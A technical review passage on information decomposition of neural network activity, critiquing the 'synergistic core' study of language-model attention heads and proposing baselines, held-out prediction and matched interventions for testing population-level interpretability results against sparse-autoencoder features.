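| BROJA | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The middle row has a rationale too. Suppose X and Y are both 0, and one observer sees X while another sees Y. Both observers know that at least one bit is 0, which rules out (1, 1) and raises the probability of the true outcome from 1/4 to 1/3. That shared knowledge is worth log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. *On extractable shared information* (2017) likewise accepts that independent sources might share some information about a target, but calls 1 bit too much.

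A better definition can't settle every such disagreement. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved that no decomposition can have all three of these properties of ordinary mutual information: it is never negative, it stays the same when outcomes are relabelled, and information about a two-part target equals the information about the first part plus the information about the second once the first is known. Their counterexample uses two independent fair bits, X and Y, as sources and a target consisting of X and M, where M records whether the bits match. The redundancy shouldn't depend on which part of the target we take first, but here it does. If we take X first, the redundancy is zero, because Y reveals nothing about X, and once X is known, the source X has nothing more to reveal about M. If we take M first, the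 redundancy is 1 bit, because anyone who knows M can work out X from either source.

*Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) gives an example in which three measures of redundancy give 0, 0.21 and 0.42 bits for the same two sources. Researchers should at least check whether their conclusions hold under a second definition of redundancy.

### Synergy without interaction

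A network can produce synergy just by adding its inputs, so synergy is not by itself a sign that the network combines them in a complex way. Suppose a unit adds two independent, normally distributed inputs and some noise, and each input accounts for a quarter of the unit's variance. Each input then carries 0.21 bits about the unit, and the two together carry 0.50 bits. Under MMI, 0.21 bits of this total are redundancy and 0.29 bits are synergy. Barrett traces the excess of synergy over redundancy to the logarithm in the definition of information. Together the inputs explain 50% of the variance, the sum of their separate shares, but because of the logarithm, the amounts of information they carry separately add up to only 0.42 bits.

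The balance between synergy and redundancy also depends on noise. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, consider two correlated sources, each with variance 20 and with a covariance of 10, and a target equal to their average plus noise. Under MMI, a noise variance of 1 gives 1.12 bits of synergy and 0.88 bits of redundancy, while a noise variance of 100 gives 0.03 bits of synergy and 0.07 bits of redundancy. Redundancy exceeds synergy once the noise variance passes about 1.9, although the sources still relate to the target in the same way.

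Two layers or two models may differ in total information for reasons unrelated to how their components interact, so comparing their synergy requires a correction. Liardi and colleagues generate many random systems with the same total information as the real one and report where the real system's synergy falls among theirs. Dividing synergy and redundancy by the total information doesn't help, since it leaves their ratio unchanged.

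### Extending the decomposition to time

PID has a single target, so it can't describe how two units jointly affect each other's futures. In *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) start from the information that the present state of two units carries about their next state. They classify this information by how the units hold it now and how they hold it one step later. There are four kinds at each step, which gives 16 parts. For example, information that is unique to one unit now and unique to the other later has moved between them. Standard information theory and PID provide 15 of the 16 equations needed to calculate the parts, and a definition of redundancy across both steps provides the last. The usual extension of MMI defines this redundancy as the smallest of the four mutual informations between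 either unit's present value and either unit's next value.

Synergy that remains synergy from one time step to the next is called persistent. In Mediano and colleagues' example, two bits change at random at every step, but their parity (whether their sum is even or odd) stays the same. Neither bit predicts anything by itself, but together they predict the next parity, so the pair has 1 bit of persistent synergy.

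MMI gives even stranger results in this setting. Two independent fair bits that keep their values pass 2 bits of information from one step to the next. By the same reasoning as before, MMI assigns 1 bit of redundancy to the present bits about the joint next state, and 1 bit to the next bits about the joint present. Solving the 16 equations gives 2 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy, with four of the other parts at −1 to balance the total. A definition that assigns no redundancy to independent bits gives the sensible answer that 1 bit of information stays unique to each. Under MMI, two units that never interact therefore have twice the persistent synergy of two that jointly preserve a parity. More generally, the persistent synergy of two unrelated units under MMI is twice the information that the less predictable unit carries about its own next value.

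### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues applied this method to Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 Lite. The units were attention heads, except in DeepSeek, a mixture-of-experts model, where they were experts. Each model answered ten prompts in each of six categories: correcting grammar, tagging parts of speech, arithmetic, common sense, creative thinking and social situations. The researchers recorded the length, or norm, of each unit's output vector over 100 generated tokens. They computed persistent synergy and persistent redundancy for every pair of units, averaged each measure over the pairs containing a given unit, and ranked the units by each average. A unit's final score is its synergy rank minus its redundancy rank.

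In every model family, the scores were highest in the middle layers, which the researchers call a synergistic core, and lowest in the early and late ones. They compare this core with the human brain, where earlier work found mostly redundant interactions in sensory and motor areas and more synergy in areas associated with complex thought. The networks of pairwise interactions were also similar to the brain's, with short paths between units in the synergistic network and separate modules in the redundant one. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the transformer architecture alone doesn't produce it.

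Three experiments tested whether the core matters to the models:

- The researchers switched off units in order of their scores, starting with the most synergistic. This changed the models' next-token predictions more than switching units off in random order.
- They added noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic units. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell more than when they disturbed random units, and disturbing the most redundant units did the least damage.
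- They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, updating the most synergistic half gave higher accuracy on MATH than updating a random half or the most redundant half. With supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

They compared the gains from reinforcement learning using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation between runs, with a correction for small samples. It was about 1.4 against random heads and 5.0 against redundant ones. With five runs per condition, the 95% intervals are roughly 0 to 2.8 for random heads and 2.5 to 7.5 for redundant ones, so the advantage over random heads could be very small. Each run's score was also its best result among several checkpoints, which inflates all the scores somewhat.

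Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two training methods to their effects on learning, with reinforcement learning promoting generalisation and supervised fine-tuning promoting memorisation. But the methods also used different training data, which could explain the contrast.

### What the score measures

The score is relative, so the most synergistic head in a network can still have more redundancy than synergy. Suppose three heads have persistent synergies of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 bits and persistent redundancies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 bits. The first head ranks highest on synergy and lowest on redundancy, which makes it the most synergistic, although it has over three times as much redundancy as synergy. Since the scores in any network average zero, some heads will always be above average. The researchers also rescale each model's scores to the same range before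 comparing models, so the comparison shows where the peak lies but not how large it is.

Heads may also get high synergy scores without cooperating. The calculation for two unchanging bits implies that heads whose norms are steady from token to token, but unrelated to those of other heads, would get high synergy and low redundancy under MMI. If training makes the middle-layer heads steadier and less related to one another, a core would appear without any integration of information. The study's methods section defines redundancy by I_min, whereas *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* describes the same study as using MMI, but both definitions give the same result for the unchanging bits. A good control would pair one head's norms from one prompt with another head's norms from a different prompt. This keeps each head's steadiness but removes any interaction,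 so a core that still appeared would not be evidence of cooperation.

The experiments have a similar problem with depth. Because the scores peak in the middle layers, the most synergistic heads are mostly in those layers and the most redundant ones are mostly in the outer layers, while random heads come from throughout the network. The study doesn't report a comparison with random heads drawn from the same layers. Its results would look much the same if middle-layer heads mattered more for mathematics for a reason unrelated to synergy. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring heads within each layer would test this. If disturbing or training the high-scoring heads still had a larger effect, the score would provide information beyond which layer a head is in.

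Using only norms can also hide synergy. Suppose two heads each write either a fixed vector or its negative, and the next layer responds to whether their signs match. This is another XOR case, but both norms are constant, so the analysis finds no information. Because the norms are also the target, the study measures how well pairs of heads predict their own future output sizes, not how well they predict the model's answer. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the study also left out the MLPs.

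### From pairs to larger groups

Pairwise synergy is a poor guide to the synergy of a larger group. If a target records whether an odd number of three independent bits are on, all three bits together determine it, but no single bit or pair reveals anything about it, so a pairwise analysis would find zero synergy. A pair can also be synergistic without the network as a whole depending on that combination. For example, two attention heads may jointly carry information that neither has alone, while a third head carries it by itself.

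Decomposing larger groups fully isn't practical, because the number of parts grows from 4 for two sources to 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and nearly 8 million for six. *Claims of emergence* suggests grouping the heads into a handful of functional modules and decomposing those exactly. Another option is the O-information, which measures the balance between redundancy and synergy in a group of any size. It scales better, but a group with little of either can have the same score as one with a lot of both.

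### The dispute over emergence

AI researchers often call an ability "emergent" when they can't trace it to any one component. In *Claims of emergence*, a position paper from October 2026, Christoph Riedl and Fernando Rosas propose a stricter criterion, under which a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. They argue that this criterion makes claims of emergence testable and doesn't depend on how performance is scored. Dependence on scoring is a common complaint about claims that abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Their first example is the study of the synergistic core, which Rosas also co-wrote.

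The example fits the criterion loosely, because the core study's target is the heads' future norms, not a task outcome. According to the paper's own guidelines, pairwise rankings of heads miss higher-order synergy and need a null model, and causal claims need ablation. The guidelines also include a warning that synergy in a system's behaviour doesn't imply a mechanism in which many parts interact, as the unit that merely adds its inputs also shows.

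A second example shows that more synergy isn't always better. In an experiment by Riedl, language-model agents worked in groups of ten. Each agent proposed a number, and the group's numbers had to add up to a hidden total. The agents learned only whether their sum was too high or too low. Groups with no special instructions had strong synergy over time but little coordination. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their interaction did. This suggests that the agents needed both different roles and a shared goal.

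The weakest part of the case is the definition of emergence, which is precise but covers cases that few people would call emergent. The paper discusses people who work with an AI to solve problems that neither could solve alone, and considers the objection that the AI may only be drawing out what the person already knew. Riedl and Rosas reply that this is synergy by definition, since the knowledge affects the answer only when both are present. By that standard, a cue word that helps someone remember something also produces emergence.

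Riedl and Rosas also answer critics who think PID is the wrong foundation. They say simpler measures mix up synergy and redundancy, so researchers need the distinction even if they never compute the full decomposition. Matthias and colleagues also defend PID, despite their proof. They call abandoning it premature, since there are principled reasons to give up one property or another, and networks trained with PID-based objectives learn well. But they find it understandable that some researchers would abandon PID, and point out that those researchers would still have measures that need no new definition of redundancy.

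One such measure takes the information that both units together carry about their joint future and subtracts the information that each carries about its own future. It gives 0 for the two unchanging bits and 1 bit for the pair that preserves its parity, so it compares these cases correctly, unlike MMI. However, it also gives 1 bit when one unit merely copies another, and it can be negative when units are redundant. Applying it to the recorded norms would quickly test whether the synergistic core depends on the definition of redundancy.

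## Testing whether a population-level result adds to feature-level analysis

A population statistic can be correct and still add nothing to a list of features. It may follow from the units' separate activity, their covariance or the input text, or it may describe something the network doesn't use. Researchers can check for these problems with baselines, prediction of new activations, interventions, and trials on systems they already understand. Baselines take the least work, so they should come first.

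### Baselines that keep part of the data

Each baseline preserves some properties of the real data and removes others. If a baseline produces the same result as the real data, the preserved properties are enough to explain it.

| Baseline | What it preserves | What an unchanged result means |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit's activations shuffled separately across rows | Each unit's own distribution | The result doesn't depend on relations between units |
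| Gaussian surrogate | Every mean and covariance | The covariance matrix already contains the result |
| Same architecture with random weights, on the same text | Architecture and text | Training did not produce the result |
| Labels that a script assigns to the text | Dependence within the text | The result is no evidence of a link inside the network |

The unit-wise shuffle is the easiest to beat, which made it a weak control for the dependence graph of Gemma 2 27B.

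To make a Gaussian surrogate, a researcher computes the mean m and covariance matrix C of the activations, finds a matrix L with LLᵀ = C, and generates new rows as m + Lz, where z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Suppose the real activations of two units lie evenly around a circle. The surrogate has the same covariance matrix, but some of its points fall inside the circle. The participation ratio depends only on the covariance matrix, so it is 2 for both datasets. The TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension is about 1 for the circle and 2 for the surrogate, so it reflects structure that the covariance matrix doesn't capture.

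For units that are zero on most tokens, this surrogate is too weak a test because it produces negative values that the real units never take. A better version replaces each unit's surrogate values with its real values in the same rank order, which restores the unit's distribution and roughly preserves the correlations.

Repeating an analysis on an untrained network tests whether the result depends on learning. Heap and colleagues found that automatic descriptions of SAE latents can fail this test. A result that passes is still not enough to show that the network combines two concepts, because a network trained on English also learns which concepts occur together.

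### A correlation that comes from the text

Suppose one unit is active on capitalised words and another on people's names. In a hypothetical corpus, 10% of tokens are capitalised, 4% are names, and 3.8% are both. If each unit follows its property perfectly, their correlation is

(0.038 − 0.1 × 0.04) / √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.04 × 0.96) = 0.58

The network may compute the two properties by entirely separate routes. For a text baseline, a researcher writes a script that marks whether each token is capitalised and whether it is a name, then correlates the two sets of marks. The correlation is again 0.58, even though the script doesn't use the network.

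Suppose a different network does use capitals to recognise names. Its name unit is active on 90% of capitalised names, 50% of lower-case names, 10% of other capitalised words and no other words. In the same corpus, the correlation between its two units is 0.61, which is easily mistaken for 0.58.

Text in which the two properties are independent can distinguish the two networks. When it contains equal numbers of capitalised names, lower-case names, other capitalised words and other lower-case words, the correlation is 0 in the first network and 0.26 in the second. The text must stay fairly natural, or the network may behave unusually on it. Many latents also respond to properties that a simple script can't detect. A language model can label the tokens instead, but the baseline then depends on how well someone has described the latents.

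### Predicting new activations

A model of joint activity should predict activations on text that played no part in fitting it. For on/off units, the natural score is the gain in bits per token over a model that treats the units as independent:

gain = average of log₂ [P_joint(s) / P_independent(s)]

where s is the pattern of active units on a new token. For the units that follow capitals and names perfectly, the independent model needs 0.71 bits per token to describe their activity and the joint model needs 0.59, a gain of about 0.13 bits.

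The population-level result fails the test if the gain is zero or less, which can happen even if the units are dependent. A model with k extra parameters fitted to n independent tokens loses roughly k/(2n ln 2) bits per token through overfitting. A pairwise model of 100 latents has 4,950 couplings, so with 50,000 independent tokens it loses about 0.07 bits per token. If two rare latents never occur together in the training text, an unpenalised fit gives their co-occurrence a probability of zero, and a single co-occurrence in the new text makes the loss infinite. The fit therefore needs a penalty. Each document should also go entirely into either the training set or the test set.

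A pairwise model should also predict better than a model with a few text types and no couplings, not just better than the independent model. Otherwise, the couplings add nothing. In the earlier mixture of half prose and half code, for example, units are on for 5% of tokens in prose and 20% in code but are otherwise independent. For 100 units, the best joint model gains about 3 bits per token over the independent one, and a single label for prose or code accounts for all of that gain.

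### Intervening with matched controls

To test whether the network uses the structure, a researcher can remove or change it and compare the effect with that of an equally large change elsewhere. If the structure is a group of units, the control should be a group of the same size in the same layer, with similar activity. The experiments on synergistic heads lacked this kind of control, so their effects might come from the heads' depth in the network.

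A unit's activity can be a poor guide to what it does. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, studied a small recurrent network that predicts a chaotic time series. Training changed only the network's readout. They measured each unit's contribution at each moment by removing many combinations of units. Many contributions looked quite unlike the recorded activity, and one unit barely fluctuated but contributed a great deal to the output. Later weights can amplify a small signal. For example, a unit with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a readout weight of 100 affects the output as much as a unit with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1. Any statistic that ranks directions by variance would miss the first unit.

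Their measure of contribution is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It is the average change in the outcome when a unit joins a group, taken over all orders in which the units could join. The values always add up to the whole outcome, which is not true of removing one unit at a time:

| Two units, full score 100 | Loss from removing either one | Loss from removing both | Shapley value of each |
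|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Both units are needed | 100 | 100 | 50 |

In the first row, single removals suggest that neither unit matters. In the second, their effects seem to account for a total of 200 points, when there are only 100 to explain. The Shapley values are the same in both rows, so distinguishing redundancy from synergy also requires reporting the effects of single and joint removals.

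*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compared single and multiple removals throughout a small network that plays an arcade game. Fakhar and Hilgetag note that functions often arise from groups of interacting elements and that a local change can have unknown effects elsewhere. Testing every combination is feasible only for small networks, since even 20 units have about a million subsets. For larger networks, researchers have to sample combinations or test a few groups identified by the population analysis.

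### A microprocessor as a test case

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied neuroscience's methods to a system that engineers understand completely. It used a simulation that tracks the state of 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. The paper treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours", and counted a transistor switching on as a spike. A satisfactory analysis would have led towards an engineer's description, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic.

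| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games and 186 for only one | No transistor is specialised for a game; they implement simple operations such as addition |
| Tuning curves | A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel | The displayed examples had no direct role in setting the brightness |
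| Joint activity of 64 transistors | Weak pairwise correlations but strong coordination across the group | The pattern did not reveal how the transistors interact |
| Average activity of regions | Rhythms, and a roughly power-law spectrum | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past helps predict another's future | True influences, such as the registers affecting the accumulator (the register that holds results) | It missed the accumulator's effect on the registers and linked two independent parts of the decoder |
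| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Little about how the chip processes information |

The third row closely matches the salamander retina, where weak pairwise correlations also accompanied strong group coordination. Since a chip with very simple interactions has the same signature, we can't infer much about the mechanism from it. Similarly, some neuroscientists regard power-law spectra as a sign of criticality, but it is hard to attribute criticality to this chip.

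The methods did find real signals, including the clock, which the six components identified without prior information about it. But Jonas and Kording chose six components by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results, then compared the components with 25 signals they already knew about. Someone without the circuit diagram might not have recognised the clock as important.

The test was also harsh in some respects. The simulation covered only the start of each game, so it missed much of what the chip can do. Jonas and Kording say that disabling transistors would have been far more informative if they could have controlled which instruction the chip was executing. Researchers can get this kind of control with a language model by using pairs of prompts that differ in one respect.

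Lindsay replied that artificial neural networks are a better test bed than a microprocessor because, like brains, they add up weighted inputs, process information in parallel and learn their connections. She also sees an advantage in not knowing the answer beforehand, since a researcher who knows it may be guided by it and then credit the method with finding it. The hand-picked components justify this worry. But systems with known answers are still the best way to catch a method that finds structure that isn't there, as Granger causality did with the decoder. A method should pass that test first and then yield a correct prediction about a network that nobody understands yet.

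### Networks that compute a known function

Training a network on a known function falls between these two cases, because the researcher knows what the network computes but not how it arranges the computation. Lampinen and colleagues, for example, trained networks on one easy and one hard feature. The imbalance between the features made unlike networks look alike under RSA, and it also affected simpler analyses. Activations formed clear groups by the easy feature along the leading principal components, which showed little trace of the hard one. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one, so a researcher sorting units into types might put them in the wrong group or discard them for responding to more than one thing.

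The same imbalance appeared in transformers and convolutional networks, and it generally persisted with other optimizers and with dropout. A feature's frequency and position in a sequence also affected how strongly networks represented it. The imbalance is a problem for feature-level methods too, because an SAE is trained to minimise squared error, and reconstructing a low-variance feature reduces that error only slightly.

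Lindsay describes another test, from 2019, on recurrent networks. Aspects of the networks' representational geometry depended on details unrelated to their function, while some features of their dynamics gave more consistent insight into the computation. In these cases, a population-level method failed because it measured the wrong property of the population.

### Missing features and unexplained variance

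Feature-level methods also have documented gaps. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average similarity of the pairs. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of latents were shared between two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on Pythia 160M, and 30% between SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B.

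Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unshared latents had good descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single SAE misses concepts that another SAE trained on the same activations would find. SAEs that use ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more consistent than those that keep a fixed number of latents active, and smaller dictionaries were more consistent than larger ones.

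A statistic computed from SAE latents, such as a dependence graph, may change when someone retrains the SAE, so it needs checking on at least one other SAE. Statistics computed from the raw activations don't have this problem, since a layer has only one covariance matrix for a given set of texts. This stability is an advantage, though it doesn't guarantee that the statistic is informative.

SAEs also leave part of the activations unexplained. In tests by Lubana and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B, SAEs that fix the number of active latents explained 71–79% of the variance in stories, web text and code, and ReLU SAEs explained 60–69%. Variance is a poor measure of importance, so these figures don't show how much of the network's information the SAEs miss. A population analysis of the residual, x − x̂, would test directly for missing structure. If its covariance spectrum looked like that of a network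 with random weights, there would be little reason to search further. If a few directions stood out, and removing them harmed the model more than removing equally large random directions, the SAE would have missed something that the model uses.

### Dependence across tokens

SAEs treat tokens as independent because their training objective sums a separate loss for each one. Lubana and colleagues show that, in Bayesian terms, this also amounts to assuming that every token needs about the same number of concepts.

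Real activations don't fit these assumptions. The number of directions in use, measured by a version of the participation ratio, rose steadily with position in the text but stayed nearly constant when the tokens within each text were shuffled. The preceding 500 tokens also accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations. Any 500 vectors would account for some of that. 500 vectors drawn at random from the activations would capture about 22% of the variance if it were spread evenly across the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations, and more if it were concentrated. The most informative comparison is with 500 tokens from an unrelated document.

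If the activations around some point vary along more directions than the SAE's fixed number of active latents, an accurate SAE must use different sets of latents for nearby points. The list of active latents then makes a gradual change in the activations look sudden.

The proposed alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation vector into two parts. An attention layer predicts as much as it can from earlier tokens, and an SAE encodes what remains. Together, the two parts explained 73–79% of the variance, about as much as an ordinary SAE, so the method describes the activations differently but not more completely.

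The predictable part followed slow changes in the text. Its CKA with the slowly varying half of the activations was 0.75, compared with about 0.36 for ordinary SAEs. In 50 short stories, the predictable part was similar for tokens within an event and different across events. In conversations, it separated the user's words from the assistant's, although the method was trained on a model without chat training.

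These results show that the predictable part contains slow structure, but they show less clearly that ordinary SAEs lack it. SAE training does not reward consistency between tokens, but a latent can still stay active throughout a French document. A moving average of ordinary latents over the preceding tokens would also be smooth and would probably follow events better than single-token latents do. If it followed them as well as the predictable part does, the ordinary latents already contained that information.

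The same doubt applies to Lubana and colleagues' test on misleading sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. In the predictable part, phrases were about as similar to each other in these sentences as in unambiguous versions. Lubana and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the predictable part tracks the correct grammar, but a representation that changes little from word to word could give the same result.

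Their intervention is better evidence. They gave the model a 500-step random walk among nine words arranged in a grid, and the model had to infer the grid from the sequence. Replacing the last token's representation with that of another word in the grid changed the predictions as expected for four of the nine words. They report no such success with ordinary SAEs in their main analysis. The success rate is modest, but the grid exists only in the prompt, so the model can't have memorised it.

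### Curved representations and their features

Gurnee and colleagues described the line-breaking mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku both as a family of features and as a curve that represents the character count. Attention heads transform this curve so that the model can compare the count with the line width. The model then combines the remaining space with the length of the next word to determine whether the word fits.

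The two descriptions are closely related. Let fₖ(c) be the activation of feature k when the count is c, and let dₖ be the feature's direction. The curve is then approximately

x(c) = Σ fₖ(c) dₖ

Anyone who has all of the SAE's activations and directions can therefore reconstruct the curve. But people usually read an SAE as a list of verbal descriptions, such as "active between 35 and 45 characters", which leaves out the directions and how the activations overlap.

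The geometric description is still useful because "the heads rotate the curve" replaces a long list of interactions between individual features. It also suggests moving the activation along the curve to see whether the model breaks the line earlier or later. Such a test can also count against a geometric description, as it did in the experiments on days of the week, where positions between the days turned out to mean nothing.

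### Neural chunking

Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) claim in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* that a population-level method has an advantage over popular interpretability methods. They look for recurring patterns of activity across many units. They borrow the idea of chunking from psychology, where it means grouping parts that often occur together, as when we hear a familiar word instead of separate sounds.

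The paper's clearest results come from small recurrent networks trained on artificial sequences, such as "ABCD" scattered among repetitions of "E". In a network with 12 units, replacing each unit's activation with the number of its nearest cluster turned every state into a string of 12 digits. A lookup table from these strings to the current letter was perfectly accurate on new sequences. Replacing the network's state with one from elsewhere in the sequence changed its next prediction as expected. Training also increased the number of distinct states when the same letters had different continuations in different contexts. These experiments include a known answer, an intervention and an untrained baseline, which is more than most population studies of language models have.

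Population averaging was used to detect chosen words, such as "cheese", from the activations of LLaMA-3-8B. The method averages the activations at every position where the word occurs, then keeps the units that stay within a set tolerance of their average at all those positions. A new activation vector counts as "cheese" if its distance from the average, over the selected units, is small enough. In a comparison using "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake", population averaging generally detected the words better than the most active latents of a pretrained sparse autoencoder (SAE).

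This comparison doesn't show that population-level methods find more than feature-level ones. Population averaging uses labels to build its detector from any number of units. The SAE learned its latents without labels, and the researchers used labels only to select latents and set their thresholds. A fair test would train one classifier on all the latents and another on the raw activations, using the same labels. The task is also easy, since the word to be detected has just appeared in the network's input.

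Population averaging also ignores dependence between units. It checks each unit's tolerance separately and then adds up the squared deviations, as a researcher would if the units were independent and equally variable. The selection rule doesn't require a unit to behave differently on other words, so a unit that is close to zero on every token would qualify. The method is more like a feature-level search for the typical activation of a named concept across many units.

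Setting the selected units to their "cheese" values led the model to write about cheese, and setting them to zero could make it avoid the word. As a matched control, zeroing the same number of other units with similar activity would show whether the effect is specific to the selected units.

Wu and colleagues also have a version that needs no labels. It learns 2,000 patterns and represents each activation vector by the most similar one, much like an SAE with only one active latent at a time. In the tenth layer, the cosine similarity between a vector and its best pattern was typically about 0.5, so the pattern accounted for only about 25% of the vector's squared length. Some patterns matched parts of speech well, but the method is still far from being able to replace an SAE.

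### Naming and steering

The best argument for feature-level methods is that their results are easier to use. A feature has a description that researchers can check on new text and a direction they can add to the activations to change the model's output. Most population statistics provide neither. If a layer's participation ratio is 50, infinitely many changes to the activations would lower it to 40, and the statistic doesn't indicate which to choose. CKA can be close to 1 even when one system lacks a feature that the other uses. Researchers can't directly change a coupling between two latents in the same layer, because no weight connects them.

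This argument has limits. Descriptions of features are often imperfect. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, they scored 0.72 on average at predicting which texts would activate a latent, where guessing would score about 0.5. Steering doesn't require an SAE, as the experiment with "cheese" shows. And a reliable effect doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation. Disabling any one of 186 transistors reliably stopped one game and left the other two working, but calling any of them "the Donkey Kong transistor" would have been wrong.

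A statistic can also be useful when it doesn't correspond to a named feature or a direction in activation space. The geometric measures that predicted which image networks would do better on new classes could help someone choose between models without interpreting their features. But to help explain how a network computes something, a population-level result has to lead to an intervention that researchers would not have thought to try from the feature list alone.

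One way to test whether a population-level result adds anything is to have two groups predict how a model will respond to a set of interventions. Both groups would receive the same latents, with their descriptions, directions and individual effects. The second group would also receive the population-level result, such as a dependence graph, a curve or a set of synergistic pairs. Some interventions would change several latents at once, since individual effects are least likely to be enough to predict those responses. If the second group's predictions were no better than the first's, the population-level result would have added nothing to the prediction of the model's responses.
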